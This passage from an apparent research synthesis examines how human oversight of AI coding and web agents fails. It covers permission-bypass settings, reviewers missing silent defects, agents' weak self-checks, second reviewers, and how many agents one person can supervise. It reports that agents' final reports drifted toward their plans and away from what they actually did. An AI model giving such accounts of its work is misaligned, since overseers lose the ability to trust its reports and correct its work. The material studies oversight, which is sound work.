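Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests. A rule that allows every Python command is much broader than it looks, because a Python script can do nearly anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set such a rule.

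*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes 290 reports of damaged files, of which 80 involved automatic approval that the user had chosen, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. People who complain about lost files aren't a fair sample of users, so the proportions may differ among users in general.

One person's impatience can remove approval prompts for teammates, because Claude Code lets a team store its permission settings with the project's code, so that every developer receives them. If the release team's developer adds the Python rule to the shared settings, a tester who has chosen manual mode to approve each command will see no prompt when the agent runs its conversion script. Auto mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists as the built-in starting mode in recent versions, suspends rules that broad,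 but they apply again as soon as someone switches to manual mode.

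## How people miss errors in an agent's finished work

When an agent finishes a job, someone has to decide whether to use the script, spreadsheet or answer it produced, whereas an approval prompt covers only a single action. In experiments, people spend minutes reviewing the finished work and usually look for mistakes, but they miss about half of them, and sometimes more.

Reviewers often did not produce the work they are checking and know it only superficially. In 41% of cases in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer committed to the project. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when somebody else had created the code, "my understanding of it is very surface level".

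### A program that ignored refunds

Dissanayake and colleagues followed such reviews step by step. Their 36 participants each did two rounds of three short Python tasks with a coding agent that wrote its solutions straight into the file. In each round, one solution was correct, one contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and one contained a silent defect.

Participants could move on only when the code passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the task description or question the agent.

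One task was a billing program that adds up what each member owes from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, so a member who paid 50 and got 50 back would still have a total of 50. Rerunning the supplied example doesn't necessarily reveal this, and neither does testing a cancelled charge, although that is a sensible thing to try. Testing a charge with an equal refund does reveal it, because the total should be zero. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code.

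### Where the errors got through

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. They worked out how far each participant got towards fixing it.

| Step | Tasks that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
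| A check produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

The overall rate is the product of the shares:

65/71 × 40/65 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71, or 37%

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading and editing the code. That brought the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

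Four of the five steps each lose between 8% and 14% of the tasks that reach them, but the step from making any check to making a relevant one loses 38%. Of the 43 defects that participants left in the code, 23 survived because the person made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the solution. In six other cases, the participant relied on the required check alone. In five, they tested a plausible risk that wasn't the real one. In another five, they had the evidence on screen but didn't see what it meant, and in the remaining four, the repair failed.

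Requiring everyone to check the agent's work would therefore have achieved little here. If the six people who made no extra check had made one of the usual quality, they would have fixed two or three more defects. If all 65 who did check had checked something relevant, and the later steps had gone as well as they did for those who made relevant checks, the number of defects fixed would have risen from 26 to about 42. The estimate of 42 is probably too high, because people who make generic checks may be worse at reading the results. Telling generic checks from relevant ones is also partly a matter of judgement. When a second researcher coded a sample of the participants' messages and test code, the two researchers agreed on 75% of it.

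How easily people thought of the right check depended on the task. Nine of 12 participants caught the billing error, but only one of 12 caught an error in a program that merges overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". People already know that a refund lowers a bill, so they could get the test almost directly from the description of the billing task. To find the timetable error, they had to think of trying two classes where one ends exactly when the next begins. Like that check, the release team's record count is easy to do but also easy to overlook.

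### Why people check the wrong thing

Part of the reason may be how programmers compare code with a description. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions apiece, each with an assertion written by an LLM. An assertion is a line of code that checks that something is true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. About half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance.

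At these rates, human review adds very little. Suppose an LLM writes 100 assertions and 90 are correct. The reviewer accepts about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. This raises the share of correct assertions from 90% to 93%, but the reviewer also rejects about 23 correct ones. Reviewers might behave differently if they knew that most assertions were correct, but they would probably accept more, including more incorrect ones.

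In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often went through the requirements one at a time and looked for the matching part of the assertion. This works well for finding a missing requirement, but badly when every requirement seems to have a match and one match is subtly wrong. For example, one function returned the items that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty assertion seemed to cover all of this, but it rejected the right answer if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it in the main experiment caught the error.

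A single counterexample would have exposed the error, but the programmers mostly looked for counterexamples after they had become suspicious. They judged an assertion to be wrong in 29 responses. They used a counterexample in 18 of these, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed an impression they already had. When a defect shows no signs, people have no reason to suspect it, so they may never look for the counterexample that would reveal it.

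Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the agent to prevent or catch errors. One asked it to handle the edge cases, and another had it write the tests and then ran them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable an agent's checks of its own work are. For ten agents working on command-line tasks, they found the point at which each had a complete solution and compared the result of the agent's own check with that of the official test.

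The agents checked their work 99.5% of the time and detected 61% of their wrong solutions. When an agent reported an error, there was one in 93% of cases, but when it found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Like the human reviewers, nearly all the agents checked the work, and the failures came at later steps.

That 52% partly reflects how hard the tasks were. Only about 31% of the solutions were correct before the check, by a rough calculation from the published averages. If an agent got 90% of its jobs right before the check, the same check would leave an error in about 4.5% of the jobs that passed, compared with 10% without it. The check requires no work from the reviewer, but the remaining errors are the ones the agent's own checks miss. For example, an agent whose code ignores refunds may well write a test that ignores them too.

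### Sensible steps and wrong answers

People also judge an agent's work by how the agent did it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and could follow its work in a written record with screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

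Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick against each one the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. But each summary came with its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have scored lowest because its tasks were harder.

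People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart can show that the agent opened the page with the prices and then did the sum, but not that it took a price from the wrong row. A sensible method makes a right answer more likely, but most of the mistakes in these studies happened while the agent was following one. The release team's agent would look equally reasonable if it exported the records, converted them and ran the tests, as a good developer would.

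Developers do something similar at work. Several whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. "I just look at the plan", said one, who didn't care what happened in between. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, give a good reason to doubt this habit. They compared what agents in the *SWE-chat* sessions had planned, what they did according to the automatic log, and what they reported at the end.

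The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. But the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed a human correction, so a reviewer can't use the amount of detail to tell whether something needs attention. The more an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This comparison is crude, because it sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, a close match between the report and the plan may be poor evidence that the agent followed the plan. If the release team's plan included a comparison of the old and new records and the agent skipped it, the tester could easily think it had been done.

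A polished result may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced something finished, such as a document or a program, with 8,621 in which it did not. Users in the first group were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question the model's reasoning (3.1). The differences are small, and some users may have tested their programs outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

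### Confidence and effort

Reviewers who miss an error usually feel sure of their work. In the programming experiment, participants rated their confidence in the final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%). In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so asking them how confident they were would have revealed little about whether they had fixed it.

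Dissanayake and colleagues got better results when they also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. The average rating was 4.14 for defects participants caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person with themselves, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. A manager could therefore learn something from a tester who says she checked less carefully than usual, but not from ranking testers by how careful they say they are.

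Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. But in the assertion experiment, which involved no repairs, programmers also took longer to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). However, participants spent longer on the timetable task (8.7 minutes), where almost everyone missed the error, than on the billing task (6.1 minutes), where most people found it.

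Participants who resolved a defect typed and moved the mouse at about the same rate as those who missed one, but they spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward people who missed defects.

Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to judge assertions, some of which came with a plain-English comment. Even accurate comments did not make the programmers significantly better at judging the assertions. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5) but, if anything, less accurate (54% against 63%).

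For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the agent's full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who caught a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds rather than 271. They were also slightly more accurate with it, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) compared with 35 (73%).

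Judging by the published averages, the two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Their confidence in those 11 mistaken judgements was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old, a large but very uncertain difference (standardised effect 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88).

The ticks on the new display may have contributed. The researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting one, the participant saw a green tick. A tool that generates a checklist from an agent's record could easily repeat the agent's mistakes, and a tick looks more like the result of an independent check than a log entry does.

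*HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that showed 14 people the live web pages behind an agent's answer, with the relevant passages highlighted. With this interface, they took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 seconds with an ordinary display. When the agent was wrong, they gave the right answer in 68% of trials with the new interface and 61% with the ordinary one, a difference of two trials out of 28. Faster checking is valuable because people check less when it takes more effort, but neither study shows that its display helped people find more errors.

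### Skill, feedback and the effect of a visible failure

Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects in the agent's code, intermediate programmers caught 39% and advanced programmers caught 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because daily use teaches people little about defects they never notice.

The evidence on skill is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the experiment had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who rated their own ability. In the larger assertion experiment, neither programming experience nor knowledge of Python predicted who judged correctly. Perhaps skill helps more when people have to invent their own tests than when they judge a single line of logic. In both experiments, people who did worse were no less confident. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they tend to trust an agent when it uses a library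 or language they don't know, so they check its work least when they know too little to check it well.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check, which about 92% did in the first round and 91% in the second. But they got better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it, doing so in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

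Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant, who had thought all three went well but had failed a task, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence barely changed (4.17 in the first round, 4.09 in the second), even though many had just learned that it was misplaced.

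When a silent defect came in the task right after a check had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. If the effect is real, a single success was enough to make people less careful again.

Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not a visible failure had come earlier in the same round, so failures did not make them more careful overall. In real work, an agent might produce dozens of correct results between a visible failure and the next silent defect, and by then the effect of even a strong reminder would probably have faded.

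## Whether a second person catches what the first one missed

Programmers working on their own to review a coding agent's work left more than half of its silent defects in place. An obvious remedy is to add a second reviewer. Two radiologists often read the same mammogram, for example, and two nurses may calculate the same dose. In the release team, the tester would check the conversion script after the developer approved it.

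### What a second check should add

The share of errors that gets past two people is:

Both miss = (share the first person misses) × (share of those that the second person also misses)

The case for a second checker usually assumes that the two people's misses are independent, meaning that the second person is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first person missed it. The share of errors that both miss is then the product of their individual miss rates. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who finds 70% of faulty parts. Together, two such inspectors would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and so find 91%. Three would find 97.3%.

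Two people who work separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the programming experiment, 75% of participants caught the billing error and only 8% caught the timetable error, so on average they missed about 58%. If both errors were equally hard to catch, two people working separately would both miss an error 34% of the time (0.58 × 0.58). Because the errors differ in difficulty, both people would miss the billing error about 6% of the time and the timetable error 84% of the time, which averages 45%. The second person mostly catches easy errors that the first already caught. Claude Code's testers had the same weakness as a backup to the automated check, since they were least likely to refuse the dangerous commands that it missed.

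People who work together have further reasons to miss the same things. If the developer and the tester both rely on the agent's test results, a gap in the tests will mislead them both. The tester may also take the developer's approval as evidence that the script is fine. Either of them may make less effort because the other is also checking, an effect known as social loafing. Experiments can rarely separate these causes, but several have measured how much of the expected benefit of a second checker remains.

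### Two people watching one display

Skitka gave her flight task to 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in two-person crews. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the crews, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. Skitka told the pilot and co-pilot that both were responsible for monitoring the instruments, and gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

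The second person made no detectable difference. Across crews of both sizes, the average crew missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If one person misses about 31% of unannounced events, two people watching independently should miss about 10%, or 0.6 of six. With 48 crews of each size, an improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up.

It is less clear why the co-pilots helped so little. They may have left the monitoring to the pilot, or the sums they also had to do may have distracted them. Only the pilot could respond when a gauge entered the red zone, so a co-pilot who saw it had to tell the pilot. The scores count only the pilot's button presses, so they don't show whether a co-pilot missed the gauge or saw it and didn't speak up.

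Skitka also varied the training, telling some crews that they could check the aid against the gauges and map and others that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they had to check and 3.84 for those told they could. No form of training reduced the number of missed events.

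An abstract from a 1998 conference reports the opposite, that the training reduced omission errors. But the full figures in the NASA report show that only commission errors fell, as does the later journal article by Skitka et al. (2000), *Automation bias and errors*. That result is also easier to explain, because people can check a wrong instruction but have nothing to react to when an announcement is missing.

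Later experiments measured effort directly. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system cross-checked it less than people working alone, and each found 25% fewer of its failures. Together, two people found no more failures than one person alone. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* likewise reports that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. In both experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance.

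A 25% drop in each person's catch rate would not normally cancel out the benefit of a partner. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, two people who each find 45% should together find about 70%, provided their misses are independent. Reduced effort by itself would cancel the benefit only if people working alone found nearly 90%. If they found fewer than that, the partners were probably also missing the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement.

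### A robot that inspects first

Skitka's crews watched the same events at the same time, but a reviewer of an agent's work more often gets something that another party has already finished or checked. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this second situation with 42 students who looked for damaged capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked, although the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

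Everyone saw the same 320 pictures, which contained 96 defects in total. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then it missed 5 of the last 24 defects, so it found 94.8% overall. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people looked at and for how long.

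By these measures, people with the robot worked as hard as people without it. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. But people with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the 5 defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of the same 5. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. Their behavioural oversight looked intact while their effective oversight declined.

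The evidence for this difference is a little fragile. The published statistics imply that the researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.029), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because they had predicted the direction in advance.

Assuming people left the robot's correct marks alone, about 1.7 of the 96 defects got past both the robot and the person. If people had stayed as alert as those working alone, only about 0.8 would have escaped, so working after the robot roughly doubled the number of missed defects. The pair still did far better than either alone, since the robot missed 5 defects and people working alone missed about 19 (20%). A factory would therefore be making a mistake if it dropped the human check because people had become less attentive.

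It is also doubtful that having a teammate caused the lapse. The robot had marked 72 defects correctly before its first miss, so people may have come to rely on it. No group received boards from a human inspector, so the experiment can't distinguish social loafing from ordinary reliance on an accurate machine.

### When the first inspector is a person

Cymek put people in both positions in two experiments. Participants searched 320 noisy images resembling mammograms for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. The images contained only 36 Es. A frame around the images changed colour when someone took too long.

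In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, second inspectors couldn't see what the first inspectors had marked. Neither first nor second inspectors showed any sign of social loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets. At that rate, pairs whose misses were independent would have found 64%, but the actual pairs found 71%. People in the pairs also found slightly more individually than people working alone, which may be chance. At their own individual rates, pairs with independent misses would have found 73%, so their misses were very close to independent.

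These were unusually favourable conditions for a second check. The two inspectors sat apart and never spoke, and Cymek combined their results afterwards. Letters hidden in random noise probably vary much less in difficulty than errors in software do. But pairs spent about twice as long on each image as one person did and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images. The last 80 images had no marks, although they contained nine targets.

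| Second experiment | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms per session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Targets found in the last 80 images | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The second inspectors were significantly quicker than the first inspectors, but not significantly quicker than people working alone. They also raised fewer false alarms than either group, perhaps because they were reluctant to add a mark where a reliable partner had left none. They did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone. The first inspectors may have tried a little harder than usual because they knew somebody would see their work.

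The pair's 67% is somewhat artificial. Cymek combined the second inspectors' results with those of real first inspectors, who had found 44% of the last targets. But the second inspectors had seen no marks on those images. In a real pair, they would have seen their partner's marks and might have searched the rest of each image less carefully.

Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found larger effects when the first checker was visibly good. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable colleague. In another, people in a simulated chemical plant had two other jobs besides checking, and they checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. Some studies of real mammograms found that a second reading detects slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and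 another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

This work suggests that the release team's tester would be most useful if she examined the script before seeing the developer's verdict. She would probably be least careful when checking a script after a colleague with an excellent record.

### When a group has to agree

In Cymek's experiments with pairs, a target counted as found if either person marked it. Many teams instead discuss a question until they agree on one answer, so their chance of being right has to be calculated differently.

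In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The workers saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, while 92 groups of two or three strangers discussed each case by text chat and had to agree unanimously. The algorithm was right in only about 57% of the cases in the pool.

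| | Individuals | Groups | Calculation with the AI as tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% | 23% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so groups were right in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Following the AI more often could not help much because it was so inaccurate.

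The groups may have trusted the AI no more than the individuals did. Suppose that each member forms an opinion separately and agrees with the AI as often as the individuals did. Suppose also that groups of three follow their majority, and that groups of two go along with the AI when their members disagree. The last column of the table shows what this calculation predicts for the 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two, and every prediction is within three percentage points of the real figure. The calculation ignores differences between cases and anything that members learned from each other, so the close match could be partly luck.

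The chat logs support part of this explanation. Some groups opened their discussion with the AI's prediction, and some used it to settle an argument. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". Chiang and colleagues found that groups whose members judged cases in different ways relied on the AI less. These groups were no more accurate, however, so disagreement alone didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

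The decision rule matters at least as much as the number of people. Individuals in this study rejected wrong advice 47% of the time. If two such people judged independently and one objection were enough, they would reject 72% of the wrong advice, but also 60% of the correct advice. If both had to object, they would reject only 22% of the wrong advice, which is worse than one person alone. In the release team, a tester who can halt the release by herself is therefore a very different safeguard from one who must first persuade the developer.

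### Two programmers and one AI

Other people seem to have had the opposite effect in Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026), *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*. Ten pairs of computer science students who already knew each other worked on programming problems for 17 minutes under each of three conditions. In one, each student worked alone with an AI assistant. In the other two, the students worked together, either sharing one assistant or each using a private one.

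The AI wrote an estimated 23.1% of the code when students worked alone, 1.4% when two students shared an assistant and 1.2% when each partner had their own. The estimate for students working alone is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 4% to 67%), but the drop with a partner was statistically clear. About 5% of the remarks in pairs with a shared assistant gave reasons for a proposal, while students working alone gave none.

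Some participants said they didn't want a partner to see them simply copying from the AI. But in one pair that spoke little, 56% of the final code still came from the AI, which one of the two students blamed on habit.

This study didn't measure oversight directly. Daryanto and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's suggestions, so students who used less AI code may have caught more mistakes, or they may have preferred to write their own. Students completed about as many parts of the problems with a partner (1.4 to 1.5) as without one (1.7).

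Part of the conflict with Chiang's result comes from what the researchers counted. A group that agrees with COMPAS may have reached the same answer without its help, whereas a student who copies code has clearly used the AI. The programmers were also acquaintances talking to each other, while the groups were strangers behind animal avatars, so reputation probably mattered more to the programmers. But being able to see each other's conversations with the AI can't be the whole explanation, because students copied just as little when each had a private assistant.

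The most plausible explanation is that the two groups had different ways to settle a disagreement. The online workers had to choose between two answers with the AI's choice already in front of them, and they could not find out which was right. The programmers could test their code by running it. Their assistant was also set up to give hints and avoid revealing full solutions too early, so they had to do some of the thinking themselves. Neither study varied these features one at a time.

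The release team resembles both. Like the programmers, it can settle the question by running a check. But its agent delivers a finished script, and if the developer and tester disagree about whether to examine it further, the easiest way to end the argument is to use the script as it is.

### Feeling responsible and checking

The programming study shows that feeling responsible can be only loosely connected to checking carefully, so putting a person's name on a decision, as organisations often do, may not make that person look more carefully. Students rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 6.05 when a pair shared an assistant, 2.60 when each partner had a private one and 2.80 when students worked alone. Yet pairs with private assistants copied as little AI code as pairs that shared one.

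In the circuit-board experiment, people who worked with the robot missed more defects than those who worked without it, even though both groups reported similar responsibility, effort and performance. Asking them whether they felt responsible would not have revealed the problem.

People don't necessarily feel less responsible because an AI is involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 296 to 602 participants each. Participants read about a bank's two-member loan team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but weren't told which member had caused it. They divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and assigned the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a human colleague.

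In one study, people who imagined themselves in the team took 48 points of responsibility with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this was partly because people saw the AI as less autonomous, and therefore less answerable for what it did. This is some evidence against the common worry that people will simply blame the machine. But it concerns blame for an imagined mistake that has already been discovered, not whether people check for mistakes in the first place. The tester could fully accept her share of the blame for the lost customers even if she hadn't counted the records.

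The feeling can weaken in real decisions if the person has no choice to make. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI disabled actions it had judged unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

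Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and they decided faster and more accurately. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in responsibility, speed or accuracy. Having one real alternative was apparently enough for people to feel that the decision was theirs.

Participants with one option were more accurate, but this is little evidence of better judgement, because on the first nine flights the AI always left the correct action available and they could succeed by accepting the only option. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants rejected all the actions in only about 2% of decisions, but rejection could not save the drone either. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who feel less responsible are worse at stopping an AI's mistake. Faas and colleagues regard rejection under these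 conditions as a pseudo-choice. A coding agent's permission prompt also offers the user one proposed action to accept or refuse, but refusing it does prevent the harm.

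## Who keeps track when several people share several agents

A second reviewer helps only if somebody knows what needs reviewing, which is harder to know when every member of a team directs agents. Suppose the developer now runs three agents, the tester two and the release manager one. One of the developer's agents converts the customer records and leaves notes for the tester's agent, which mention that it skipped 200 records with no email address. The tester's agent reads the notes, treats the missing records as the other agent's responsibility, runs its own tests and reports to the release manager's agent that the data has passed. Each person then gets an accurate summary from their own agent, but the important fact, that 200 records were skipped, is in a file that no person has opened.

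Some developers already use agents to check other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who assigned agents to notice when another agent was stuck. It also describes an "Advisor" agent that sends faults back to an "Implementer" agent until the Advisor finds no more. These loops remove obvious mistakes before a person looks, but the person also sees less of how the work was done. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function by hand to make up for this, "just to keep the map in my head".

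### How many agents one person can supervise

Robot researchers faced this question twenty years ago. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an estimate in 2004 for people directing search-and-rescue robots. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control at the same time. In its simplest form:

fan-out = (time a robot can run unattended ÷ time it needs from the person) + 1

Suppose each of the developer's agents can work for 12 minutes before it needs her input, and she then spends 3 minutes reading the result and giving the next instruction. While one agent works, she has time to attend to four others, so she can run 5 agents (12 ÷ 3 + 1). If a proper review takes 6 minutes, she can run only 3 (12 ÷ 6 + 1).

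The extra 1 stands for the agent she is dealing with. Olsen and Wood count only active robots, so they include that agent only if it keeps working while she deals with it, as a car keeps moving while the driver steers. A coding agent that stops to wait for her answer isn't active, so four of her five agents are working at any moment.

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, not how well she oversees them, so the developer can raise hers just by reviewing less. At one minute per visit, the formula gives 13 agents. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent longer on tasks where they resolved a silent defect than on tasks where they missed it. If the developer spent the longer time on each result, she could run roughly two agents. With the shorter time, she could run about three. An employer who sets a target for agents per person therefore also limits review time.

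### Why the real number is lower

In the five-agent schedule, each agent needs 3 minutes of the developer's time in every 15, so she is busy the whole time. The schedule works only if the agents finish one after another at even intervals. If two finish together, one has to wait. If running and review times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions), a standard queueing calculation shows that about 3.2 of the five agents are working at any moment, 0.8 are under review and one is waiting. The developer has nothing to do for a fifth of the time, when all five are running.

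Switching between agents adds to the time a person spends on each one. Olsen and Wood divide that time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. Choosing and recalling take almost no time with one robot, but they take longer as the number of robots grows. If the developer needs an extra minute per visit to remember what she asked for, her fan-out drops from 5 to 4.

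Olsen and Wood tested the estimate with simulated robots of differing ability. They first measured unattended time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or got stuck, but these times were much longer than people actually left robots alone. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and gave them shorter tasks than necessary because they didn't trust the robots to handle small problems. Olsen and Wood got a better fit by timing how long each robot kept making progress between commands, although they concluded that the real relationships are more complex than the formula.

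*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a study in which the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage. It separates how long a robot can run alone from how long the person thinks it can, and finds that fan-out falls further below its upper limit as the gap between the two grows. If the developer's agents can run for 12 minutes but she returns after 6 because she expects trouble, her fan-out is 3 instead of 5.

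Overestimating how long an LLM agent can safely be left alone is probably more dangerous than underestimating it. The simplest robots in Olsen and Wood's work stopped when they hit an obstacle, so anyone could see that they needed help. An LLM agent can go on writing code, sending messages and passing tests long after it has made a mistake, so the time until it stops may be a poor measure of how long it is safe to leave it alone.

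Evidence from people who run several coding agents fits the lower estimates. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users in their own research organisation at Microsoft. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. The most that each person had ever run ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They most reliably missed errors and agents' requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. One participant returned to a session and couldn't remember what they had asked for. Another said "I'm not looking at code" and kept up by reading the agents' notes.

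Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, keeps a record of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. They also said keeping track took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. A dashboard can reduce the time people spend choosing which agent to check and recalling what it was doing, without making it easier to judge whether the work is right. If people spend the saved time on another agent, each piece of work gets no more scrutiny than before.

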